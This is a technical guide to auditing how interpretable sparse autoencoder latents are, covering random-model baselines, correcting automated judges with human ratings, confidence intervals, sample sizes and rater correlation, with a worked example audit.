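An automated judge could agree perfectly with people and still give high scores to latents that reflect nothing the model learned, because people would recognise the same patterns in the text. Null baselines address this problem, but what the result means depends on which part is random.

The simplest baseline keeps the model and dictionary unchanged but gives latents unrelated explanations. When Paulo and colleagues did this, the median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, about chance. They then tested a randomly initialised, untrained autoencoder on a trained model. Its median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained autoencoder. On detection, three quarters of the untrained autoencoder's latents scored below 0.59, while three quarters of the trained one's scored above 0.63.

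So these scores distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one. This is expected, because a random direction picks up a little of many unrelated properties, and passages from across its activation range have little in common. The annotators in the 2021 BERT study did find patterns for random directions, but they looked at the ten sentences that activated each direction most.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

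The second kind of baseline randomises the language model and trains the autoencoder normally. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting dictionary contained many latents that fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Its automated scores also differed clearly from those of the trained model's dictionary.

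*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a larger test on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the originals, replace every weight;
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
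- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs.

They scored 100 random latents from each autoencoder on fuzzing, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as explainer and judge. They measured AUROC, the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct highlight above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The 2023 result fits this pattern, since a one-layer model is also small.

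The control supports the idea that readable latents in random models come from each word having its own fixed input vector. In the control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so the autoencoder has no fixed pattern to detect. The paper leaves open whether random layers only preserve structure already present in language or also add some of their own.

The latents from random models differ in kind from those of trained models, even where the scores are close. To measure this, the researchers took the passages that activate latent $i$ most and worked out the share $q_i(v)$ of its total activation that falls on each token $v$. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

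$$H_i = -\sum_v q_i(v)\,\log_2 q_i(v)$$

With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires only on "because" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy was highest in the control, whose latents scored near chance, so high entropy suggests abstraction only in a latent that also has a good explanation.

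### Autoencoders with parts held random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised only part of the autoencoder. Their comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 is easy to misread as showing that random latents are almost as interpretable as learned ones. They tested three variants, which differ in how much the autoencoder can still learn:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it started with, but the encoder learns when the latent fires.
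- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely, and each direction can also move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which text activates each latent. The autoencoder learns only the firing threshold and the decoder.

The near-tie belongs to the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than it sounds. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, training can move the latent's direction as far as

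$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

The latent's direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{u}$. The activation vectors in this experiment have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. A latent that starts with an arbitrary direction can therefore end up with a similarity to a useful direction about thirty times as large as expected by chance.

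The automated test also depends mainly on the encoder, because it measures how well an explanation predicts when the latent fires. The encoder is still fully trained when the decoder is soft-frozen. The near-tie is good evidence that the test score depends little on how precisely the decoder has learned its directions, but it doesn't show that latents with random firing patterns are interpretable.

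The frozen encoder is the better test of that. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random live latents from each dictionary. For each latent, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, and a second copy used the explanation to classify 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent. With the encoder frozen at random weights, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so a tester who had set the pass mark there would have counted them as interpretable. The frozen dictionary did clearly worse than the fully trained one, whose latents averaged 0.90, but 30% is still a high pass rate for a baseline.

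That result looks more favorable than the scores near 0.54 for Paulo and colleagues' untrained autoencoder. Several differences could explain the gap. The frozen encoder learned its thresholds, its explanations came from the passages with the strongest activations instead of the whole activation range, and the models and judges differed. Baseline scores depend on test details, so the baseline needs the same corpus, judge, prompt and choice of passages as the real dictionary.

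| Baseline | Random part | Learned part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated explanations | The pairing of explanations and latents | Model and autoencoder | Median of 0.51 on fuzzing and detection |
| Untrained autoencoder | The whole autoencoder | Model | Median of 0.55 on fuzzing, against 0.76 |
| Autoencoder on a random model | The model's weights | Autoencoder | Close to the trained model in large Pythia models, lower in small ones |
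| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions, which can move only so far | Model and encoder | Average of 0.87, against 0.90 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine when latents fire | Model, thresholds and decoder | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |

The scores in different rows come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Across the rows, though, scores fall to near chance when no part of the autoencoder has been trained on the data, and they recover when the encoder is trained, even if the language model is untrained.

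### Whether simple latents count

One defense of automated scores is that the high scores on random models are correct, because a latent that fires on a single word is easy to understand. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* accepts a version of this argument. A random network still does something to its input, such as preserving the input's sparse structure, and the autoencoder may be describing that accurately.

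This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of readability. But people usually want an interpretable dictionary to learn about the model, and a latent that would also appear in a network with random weights reflects the text instead. If a dictionary scores 0.80 and its random-model baseline scores 0.78, the 0.80 is hardly any evidence that the dictionary has captured something the model learned. The score isn't evidence against that either, because two dictionaries can have similar scores but very different latents.

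Separating the simple latents makes the comparison more useful. Suppose that a tester scores 100 latents from each of two dictionaries, with these invented results:

| | Pass | Pass and fire on one token in any context | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 85 | 25 | 60 |
| Random-weight model | 75 | 70 | 5 |

The overall pass rates, 85% and 75%, differ by only ten points, but the trained model's dictionary has twelve times as many passing latents that respond to more than a single word. Reporting only the overall rates would suggest that training made little difference.

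Entropy alone can't separate single-word latents from those that depend on context. A latent that fires on every "stop" and one that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" both have an entropy of 0. The tester should also check how often the latent fires when its token appears. A latent that fires on 95% of the occurrences of "stop" is a single-word latent. If it fires on only 10% of them, it may depend on context or it may be unreliable, so someone should read the passages.

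### Checking other metrics against random baselines

The same problem affects dictionaries for image models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. A common measure of how similar the images that activate a latent are was nearly the same for all three. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on how well it preserved the neighbourhoods of the original activations. Either score alone could therefore make an untrained dictionary look good.

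Two of their own measures passed the check. For the first, they took photographs in which people had marked attributes or objects, such as a striped belly on a bird, and looked for the latents whose firing best matched each one. For the second, they edited images so that exactly one attribute or object changed, and tested whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. The second score fell to nearly zero for the untrained autoencoder and for random activations.

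Untrained dictionaries also matched the annotations better as they grew, because more latents mean more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size:

$$\Delta_{\text{match}} = \text{match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

This makes dictionaries of different sizes easier to compare, but the score doesn't measure what share of latents is interpretable. It is an average over attributes, and for each attribute it uses only the few latents that fit best. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could score well with a few hundred that fit the attributes well, even if the rest were uninterpretable. A latent that tracks something nobody annotated also adds nothing to the score.

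The baselines an auditor can run depend on access. An auditor who has only passages and explanations can swap the explanations between latents and rescore them. An untrained or partly frozen autoencoder requires the model's activation vectors. Training also takes time, and each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. The developer would normally need to build a random-weight version of a closed model. If the auditor can train only one baseline, a frozen encoder is a sensible choice for checking the pass mark, while a random-weight model is better for finding out how much of the dictionary reflects the text alone.

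### Correcting the machine's rate with human ratings

Automated scoring can cover a whole dictionary but may be biased, while people can rate only a sample, though their verdicts are closer to what the tester wants to know. Survey statisticians combine two such sources with the difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers use the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference.

Let $m_i$ be 1 if the machine passes latent $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_i$ be the same for the human verdict. The machine judges all $N$ latents in the sampling frame, and people rate a random sample $S$ of $n$ of them. The combined estimate is

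$$\hat{R}_{\text{comb}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i - m_i)$$

The first term is the machine's pass rate. The second is the average difference between people's ratings and the machine's in the sample, which estimates how far the machine's rate is from the rate people would have given. The machine's errors cancel out across all the random samples the tester might have drawn, so the estimate is right on average even if the machine judges poorly, though poor judgments make it less precise.

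Suppose the machine passes 85% of all latents in a large dictionary, and people rate a random 200 with these invented results:

| | Machine passes | Machine fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 136 | 4 | 140 |
| People fail | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The average difference is $(4 - 32)/200 = -0.14$, so the combined estimate is $0.85 - 0.14 = 0.71$, or 71%. The human ratings alone give 70%. The combined estimate is one point higher because the machine passed 85% of all latents but only 84% of the sample, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many poor latents by chance.

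To find the standard error, let $d_i = y_i - m_i$. This is 0 where people and machine agree, and 1 or −1 on the 36 latents where they don't. The average of $d_i^2$ is therefore $36/200 = 0.18$, and

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{comb}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.18 - (-0.14)^2}{200}} \approx 0.028, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{human}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% interval is about 65% to 77% for the combined estimate, and 64% to 76% for the human ratings alone. People would have to rate about 262 latents to match the combined estimate's smaller standard error without automated scores. At two minutes per latent, using the automated scores saves about two hours of rating.

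That gain is modest, and the 14-point correction matters much more. Because the machine judged every latent, its 85% has no sampling error, and a developer could publish it with a tiny margin of error that ignores the bias. In this example, people and the machine agree on 82% of the sample, which many readers would take as a sign that the machine's rate was about right.

### When the combination helps

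Combining the sources can also make the estimate less precise. The spread of the differences depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y - m) = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(m) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, m)$$

If the machine had passed the same share of latents but chosen them at random, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would rise to 4.1 points, worse than ignoring the machine altogether. To avoid this, the tester can give the machine's verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

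$$\hat{R}_{\lambda} = \bar{y}_S + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_{\text{all}} - \bar{m}_S), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

Here $\bar{y}_S$ and $\bar{m}_S$ are the human and machine pass rates in the sample, and $\bar{m}_{\text{all}}$ is the machine pass rate for the whole frame. A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 uses the human ratings alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 70.7% with a standard error of 2.7 points. Estimating the weight from the same 200 latents adds a little bias, which hardly matters at this sample size.

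Researchers can run automated scoring on a random sample of a very large dictionary instead of on every latent. At the Llama prices that Paulo and colleagues give, detection scoring would cost about $200,000 for 34 million latents and about $59 for a random 10,000. If people rated 200 of those 10,000, the standard error in the example would still be about 2.8 points.

The correction works only if the latents that people rate are a random sample of those the machine judged. The raters should not see the machine's verdicts or explanations before giving their own, since that could bring their verdicts closer to the machine's and make the correction too small. The tester also has to choose the judge, the prompt and the pass mark before looking at the human ratings. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the pass mark until the machine happened to agree with the human ratings of these 200 latents,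 and the standard error would be too low.

Each dictionary needs its own hand-rated sample. An automated judge might overstate the interpretable share by 14 points on one dictionary and by 5 on another, for example because the second has fewer latents with broad explanations. If the judge passed 85% of the latents in both, the corrected rates would be 71% and 80%. Using the first dictionary's correction for the second would hide this nine-point difference. For the same reason, comparing a dictionary's corrected rate with a null baseline's requires people to rate some of the baseline's latents.

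People's mistakes also carry over into the combined estimate, because it moves the machine's rate towards the human rate. If control items show that raters accept too many unclear latents, the tester can correct the combined estimate for rater error in the same way as a purely human one. Correcting before or after combining makes little difference to the estimate, but the corrected estimate's margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the raters' error rates as well as the 2.8 points from sampling.

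## How many latents must be rated

The number of latents to rate depends on the claim the ratings must support. If 80% of a dictionary's latents are interpretable, 20 ratings will usually be enough to show that more than half are, but estimating the share to within three percentage points takes nearly 700. The table gives the number of ratings needed for several common claims, assuming a simple random sample, one independent verdict per latent and two minutes per verdict.

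| Claim | Assumption | Latents to rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half are interpretable | True rate is 80% | 20 | 40 minutes |
| More than half are interpretable | True rate is 60% | 194 | 6.5 hours |
| More than 70% are interpretable | True rate is 80% | 153 | 5 hours |
| The rate is known to within 5 points | Rate is near 80% | 246 | 8 hours |
| The rate is known to within 3 points | Rate is near 80% | 683 | 23 hours |
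| At least 90% are interpretable | Every rated latent passes | 29 | 1 hour |
| At least 99% are interpretable | Every rated latent passes | 299 | 10 hours |
| One dictionary has a higher rate than another | True rates are 80% and 70% | About 290 in each | 19 hours |

In the rows that assume a true rate, a sample of the stated size succeeds about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test.

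### The margin of error for one dictionary

The textbook 95% interval for a rate, $\hat{R} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})/n}$, works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If 24 of 25 latents pass, the interval runs from 88% to 104%. If all 25 pass, its width is zero, even though the tester hasn't rated the rest of the dictionary.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

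$$\frac{\hat{R} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The centre of the interval is the pass rate after adding about two passes and two failures to the sample. This moves the centre towards 50% when the sample is small and hardly changes it when the sample is large.

| Latents rated | 60% pass | 80% pass | 96% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
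| 25 | 41% to 77% | 61% to 91% | 80% to 99% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 67% to 89% | 87% to 99% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 71% to 87% | 90% to 98% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 74% to 85% | 92% to 98% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 76% to 84% | 94% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 77% to 82% | 95% to 97% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several 95% intervals on simulated data with a known true rate. With 100 items, the textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95% even in small samples. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(80, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the Wilson interval for 80 passes out of 100.

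With a few hundred latents, the choice of interval matters much less. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of 264 successes in 300, where the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

To plan a sample, the tester guesses the rate $R$, chooses a margin $m$ and computes

$$n = \frac{z^2\,R(1-R)}{m^2}$$

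At a rate of 80%, this gives 246 latents for a margin of five points and 683 for a margin of three. Halving the margin takes four times as many ratings. A tester who doesn't know the rate should use 50%, which requires the most latents: 385 for five points and 1,068 for three.

Many published samples are much smaller than this. Ghilardi and colleagues scored 64 latents per dictionary, the human check in *From Input to Output* covered 40, and the one in *C²R* covered 30. At a rate near 80%, samples of these sizes have margins of error of about 10, 12 and 14 points. None of these studies was designed to estimate an interpretability rate, so the samples may have been adequate for their purposes, but they are a poor basis for estimating one.

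### When every latent passes

Thirty passes out of thirty looks like strong evidence for a rate near 100%. But if the true rate were 90%, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 4% of the time. The lowest rate that remains plausible after $n$ passes in a row, with one-sided 95% confidence, is

$$R_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 30$, this is 0.905, so the sample supports "at least 90%". Supporting "at least 95%" takes 59 passes in a row, and "at least 99%" takes 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 as the number of prompts a safety test needs to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5% when 1% of its answers are harmful.

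Allowing one failure raises the number of latents needed to support "at least 90%" from 29 to 46. The tester has to fix the sample size in advance. Otherwise, they could stop during a lucky run of passes, or keep going after a failure until the results looked good again.

### Why dictionary size hardly matters

It may seem that a dictionary of 34 million latents needs a far larger sample than one of 16,384. The exact standard error for a random sample of $n$ latents from $N$ is

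$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The size of the dictionary affects the margin of error only through the finite population correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of latents in the dictionary and n is the number rated. With 400 rated latents, this factor is 0.988 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.999994 for one of 34 million. If 80% of the rated latents are interpretable, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points for both dictionaries.

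Dictionary size affects the margin of error when the sample is a substantial part of the dictionary. Rating 400 of 1,024 latents would cut the margin to 3.1 points, and rating all 1,024 would remove it. Size also matters when the result is stated as a number of latents instead of a share. A margin of 3.9 points is about 640 latents in the smaller dictionary and 1.3 million in the larger one.

### Testing a threshold

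Suppose a developer has promised that more than 70% of a dictionary is interpretable. The Wilson interval around an observed rate excludes 70% if the difference is larger than sampling error would usually be at a true rate of 70%:

$$|\hat{R} - 0.7| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

An observed rate of 80% therefore excludes 70% from about 81 latents on. But 81 is too few to plan for. If the true rate is exactly 80%, about half of all samples will come in below it, so the test would have only about an even chance of succeeding. For 80% power, the tester needs

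$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{R_0(1-R_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{R_1(1-R_1)}}{R_1 - R_0}\right)^2$$

where $R_0$ is the threshold and $R_1$ the rate the tester expects. With 70% and 80%, this gives 153.

The number of latents that must be rated depends mostly on how far the dictionary's interpretable share is from the claim's threshold. The claim that "most latents are interpretable" has a threshold of 50%, so supporting it takes few ratings for a good dictionary, which may be 30 points above the threshold, and many for a mediocre one, which is closer to it.

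Sampling error can also be small compared with the effect of the pass mark. For the 141 latents in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the Wilson interval is 8% to 18% under the stricter mark and 35% to 52% under the weaker one. A larger sample would narrow both intervals, but the gap between them would remain.

### Comparing two dictionaries

A comparison takes more ratings because both rates have sampling error. For 80% power, each dictionary needs

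$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{R_A(1-R_A) + R_B(1-R_B)}{(R_A - R_B)^2}$$

Telling a rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 latents from each dictionary. Telling 80% from 60% takes about 79 from each, and 80% from 75% takes about 1,090. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of sample-size calculation.

Latents from two dictionaries have no natural pairs, so a tester comparing the dictionaries usually has to treat the samples as independent. When two language models answer the same questions, by contrast, a tester can compare them question by question, which cancels out the difficulty of each question. A tester comparing dictionaries can still cancel out some of the differences between raters by giving each rater latents from both, as the Gated study did.

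*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates how little a small comparison can show. It tests dictionaries that store far fewer learned numbers than a standard one. Language-model judges gave a label to all 25 latents sampled from the standard dictionary and to 84%, or 21 of 25, from the most compressed one. A gap of 16 points sounds substantial. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would divide the four failures so unevenly between two equally good dictionaries. All four fall in the same group with probability

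$$2 \times \binom{25}{4} \Big/ \binom{50}{4} \approx 0.11$$

which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

This test is strict with small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Their Bayesian alternative, which initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, gives a 97.5% probability that the standard dictionary has the higher rate. The counts therefore suggest a difference but don't establish one. With 25 latents in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.

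The same judges also scored each latent's coherence from 1 to 5, and these scores show a clearer difference between the dictionaries. The standard dictionary averaged 3.59 and the most compressed one 2.83, a gap about 2.6 times its standard error. A five-point scale can reveal differences between latents that would all receive a label, so it often requires fewer latents than a yes-or-no rating. However, an average score doesn't measure what share of latents is interpretable.

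A less compressed dictionary scored 3.72, which is statistically indistinguishable from the standard dictionary's score. But a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so the data don't rule out a loss of 0.4 points, about half the loss found for the most compressed dictionary. To show that two dictionaries are equally good, a tester should state the largest acceptable difference and rate enough latents to rule out anything larger.

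Comparing many dictionaries also makes false positives more likely. Five dictionaries make ten pairs, and if none of them differed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still find at least one difference about 40% of the time. *evalci* offers standard corrections and applies them to every pair, including any that a researcher might prefer not to report.

### When ratings overlap

The formulas so far treat every rating as a separate piece of evidence. Two ratings of the same latent are worth less than ratings of two different latents, because a clear latent will tend to do well both times. If each latent has $m$ ratings with correlation $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is

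$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 2023 rubric study has 412 scored intervals from 162 latents and neurons, an average of 2.54 each. If the scores within a unit had a correlation of 0.6 (an assumed figure), the effective sample size would be

$$\frac{412}{1 + 1.54 \times 0.6} \approx 214$$

The effective number would be 412 with no correlation and 162 with perfect correlation. It is smaller for latents alone, because some of the units are neurons.

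Testers don't have to guess the correlation if they have the individual ratings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which measure the overlap directly. With $y_{i,c}$ for rating $i$ of latent $c$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clust}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,c}-\bar{y})(y_{j,c}-\bar{y})$$

If ratings of the same latent tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from it are positive and the standard error grows. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction for clustering is also unreliable in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. For an interpretability rate, it is simpler to combine all the ratings of each latent into one verdict and count latents.

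Repeated ratings from the same judge model overlap even more. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* asked each judge about every latent three times, but the sample was still 25 latents, not 75. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the overlap on another task by having models classify the same items ten times. The correlations between a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. If the correlation is $\rho$, the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many times the tester asks.

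### Errors that more latents don't average away

A single rater may be stricter or more generous than most. Their standard affects every verdict, so rating more latents doesn't reduce the error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rates that different raters would give the same dictionary. If $k$ raters share $n$ latents equally, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

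Suppose the rate is 80% and $\sigma$ is eight points. If one rater judges 400 latents, the standard error is 8.2 points, and raising the number to 10,000 only reduces it to 8.0. If four raters judge 100 latents each, the standard error falls to 4.5 points with the same 400 ratings in total.

Because one rater's verdicts all share the same standard, any two of them have a correlation of $0.08^2/0.16 = 0.04$. Their effective sample size therefore can't exceed 25, however many latents the rater judges. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit. If the target is beyond that limit, no number of correlated judgments can reach it.

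*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that this effect can be large. Tracking each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. The datasets contain judgments of the safety and toxicity of text, on which people may disagree more than they do about latents.

Researchers disagree about whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to rate each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each of $n$ documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same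 number of responses over more items.

For an interpretability rate, single ratings are more efficient. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that a randomly chosen rater says yes to latent $i$. With a budget of $B$ ratings and $m$ per latent, the variance of the estimated rate, leaving aside the raters' shared standards, is

$$\frac{m\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi) + \mathrm{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]}{B}$$

This is smallest when $m = 1$. The 2024 result favouring more responses comes from comparing two models on several metrics, whereas the argument here covers only a simple average. Measuring agreement still requires two ratings for some latents, so a sensible plan is to divide the sample among several raters and have perhaps a quarter of the latents each rated by two of them.

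Automated scores have shared errors too. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents per experiment while varying the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer model or the wording of the explanation, one at a time. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, on both models and all four metrics tested.

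Some of this variation averages out because a new draw of passages raises some latents' scores and lowers others', though it can still change which latents pass. For detection, stable differences between latents explained only 18% of the variation between draws on one model and 7% on the other. Part of this instability may come from the small corpus of 320,000 tokens, in which a latent with a density of one in 10,000 fires only about 32 times.

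Changing the corpus can shift all the scores together. On one model, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, while the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Scoring 10,000 latents on each corpus would make the four simulation averages more precise but would not reduce the differences between them. A tester can measure this variation only by repeating the test on another corpus.

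### Claims about a training method

One dictionary is weak evidence that a new training method produces interpretable latents, because training runs can differ considerably.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary with one in the other, and counted the two as shared if both their encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

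The share of latents that are stable across runs depends on how many are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. An auditor with a single dictionary can still estimate which latents would recur, because six statistics from one run predicted this with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone.

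Two training runs could have the same share of interpretable latents, such as 80%, even if they had fewer than half their latents in common. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had higher detection scores on average, but many latents that appeared in only one run also had good explanations. One of these responded to formal legal language and had a detection score of 0.91, while its closest match in the other run responded to punctuation and scored 0.46.

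Conversely, a good interpretability score doesn't show that a latent will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Automated interpretability scores didn't rise steadily in the same way, and dictionaries trained on less data often scored higher than the reference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting the stability of latents across runs as well as reconstruction quality.

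To estimate a method's typical rate, a tester can divide the sample among several training runs. The formula for raters applies here too, with $k$ as the number of runs and $\sigma$ as the spread of their true rates. If the spread is four points, 400 latents from one run give a standard error of 4.5 points for the method's rate, while 80 from each of five runs give 2.7. Estimating the spread from only five rates widens the 95% margin from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors, or about 7.5 points. With one run, the tester can't estimate the spread. The Expander comparison used one run of each dictionary, so even a clear difference between its samples might not recur after retraining.

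### Rare categories need their own sample

An auditor may care less about the whole dictionary than about one subject, such as deception. Suppose that 60 of 56,000 live latents concern deception. A random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one of them on average, and about 65% of such samples would contain none. A sample would need 28,000 latents to include 30 deception latents on average. A high interpretability rate for the dictionary is therefore very little evidence about its deception latents, which may be harder to interpret than most.

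The auditor needs a separate list of candidates. To build it, the auditor can search the explanations for words such as "lie" and "mislead", or run deceptive texts and similar honest ones through the model and record which latents fire more on the deceptive ones. The second method can find latents whose explanations are wrong. If the list has 60 latents, the auditor can rate all of them in two hours, so there is no sampling error.

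The resulting rate applies only to the list, which may have missed some deception latents. To check, the auditor could sample latents that aren't on the list. But finding no deception latents among 3,000 of these would only show that their share is probably below one in 1,000. The list could still have missed about 56, almost as many as the auditor found.

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about tests for rare harms. Below a certain harm rate, no practical number of ordinary prompts can provide much evidence of safety, and a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply is more efficient. For latents, this means using better searches. If two independent searches produce nearly the same list of latents, the auditor has some reason to think few are missing.

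### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a dictionary has 65,536 latents, of which 56,000 fire at least once on the test corpus. An auditor draws 400 of these using a public seed and divides them among four raters. The raters also see 60 control latents from a model with random weights. Rating takes about 15 hours in total.

Of the 400 live latents, 292 pass, or 73% (Wilson interval 68% to 77%). Counting silent latents as failures, the rate for the whole dictionary is 62% (interval 58% to 66%). Fifteen of the 60 controls also pass, or 25% (interval 16% to 37%).

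| Published sentence | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| "Most live latents are interpretable." | Supports it: the interval starts at 68%. |
| "Most of the dictionary's latents are interpretable." | Supports it: the interval starts at 58%, even with silent latents as failures. |
| "At least 70% of live latents are interpretable." | Leaves it open: 70% is inside the interval. |
| "More than 80% of live latents are interpretable." | Refutes it: the interval ends at 77%. |
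| "We found 65,000 interpretable latents." | Refutes it: the estimate is about 41,000. |
| "The latents are easier to interpret than those from a random-weight model." | Supports it: the difference is 48 points, with an interval of 35 to 58. |
| "73% of live latents represent something the model learned." | Doesn't support it: raters also accepted a quarter of the latents from a model that had learned nothing. |
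| "When a latent fires, there is a 73% chance that it is interpretable." | Doesn't support it: the sample counts latents equally, not by how often they fire. |
| "Our training method makes 73% of live latents interpretable." | Doesn't support it: the auditor tested one run. |
| "The deception latents are interpretable." | Doesn't support it: the sample probably contains none. |

If the true rate is 73%, settling the claim of "at least 70%" would take about 1,800 ratings, more than four times as many as the auditor collected. The developer could instead claim "at least two-thirds", which the existing sample supports.

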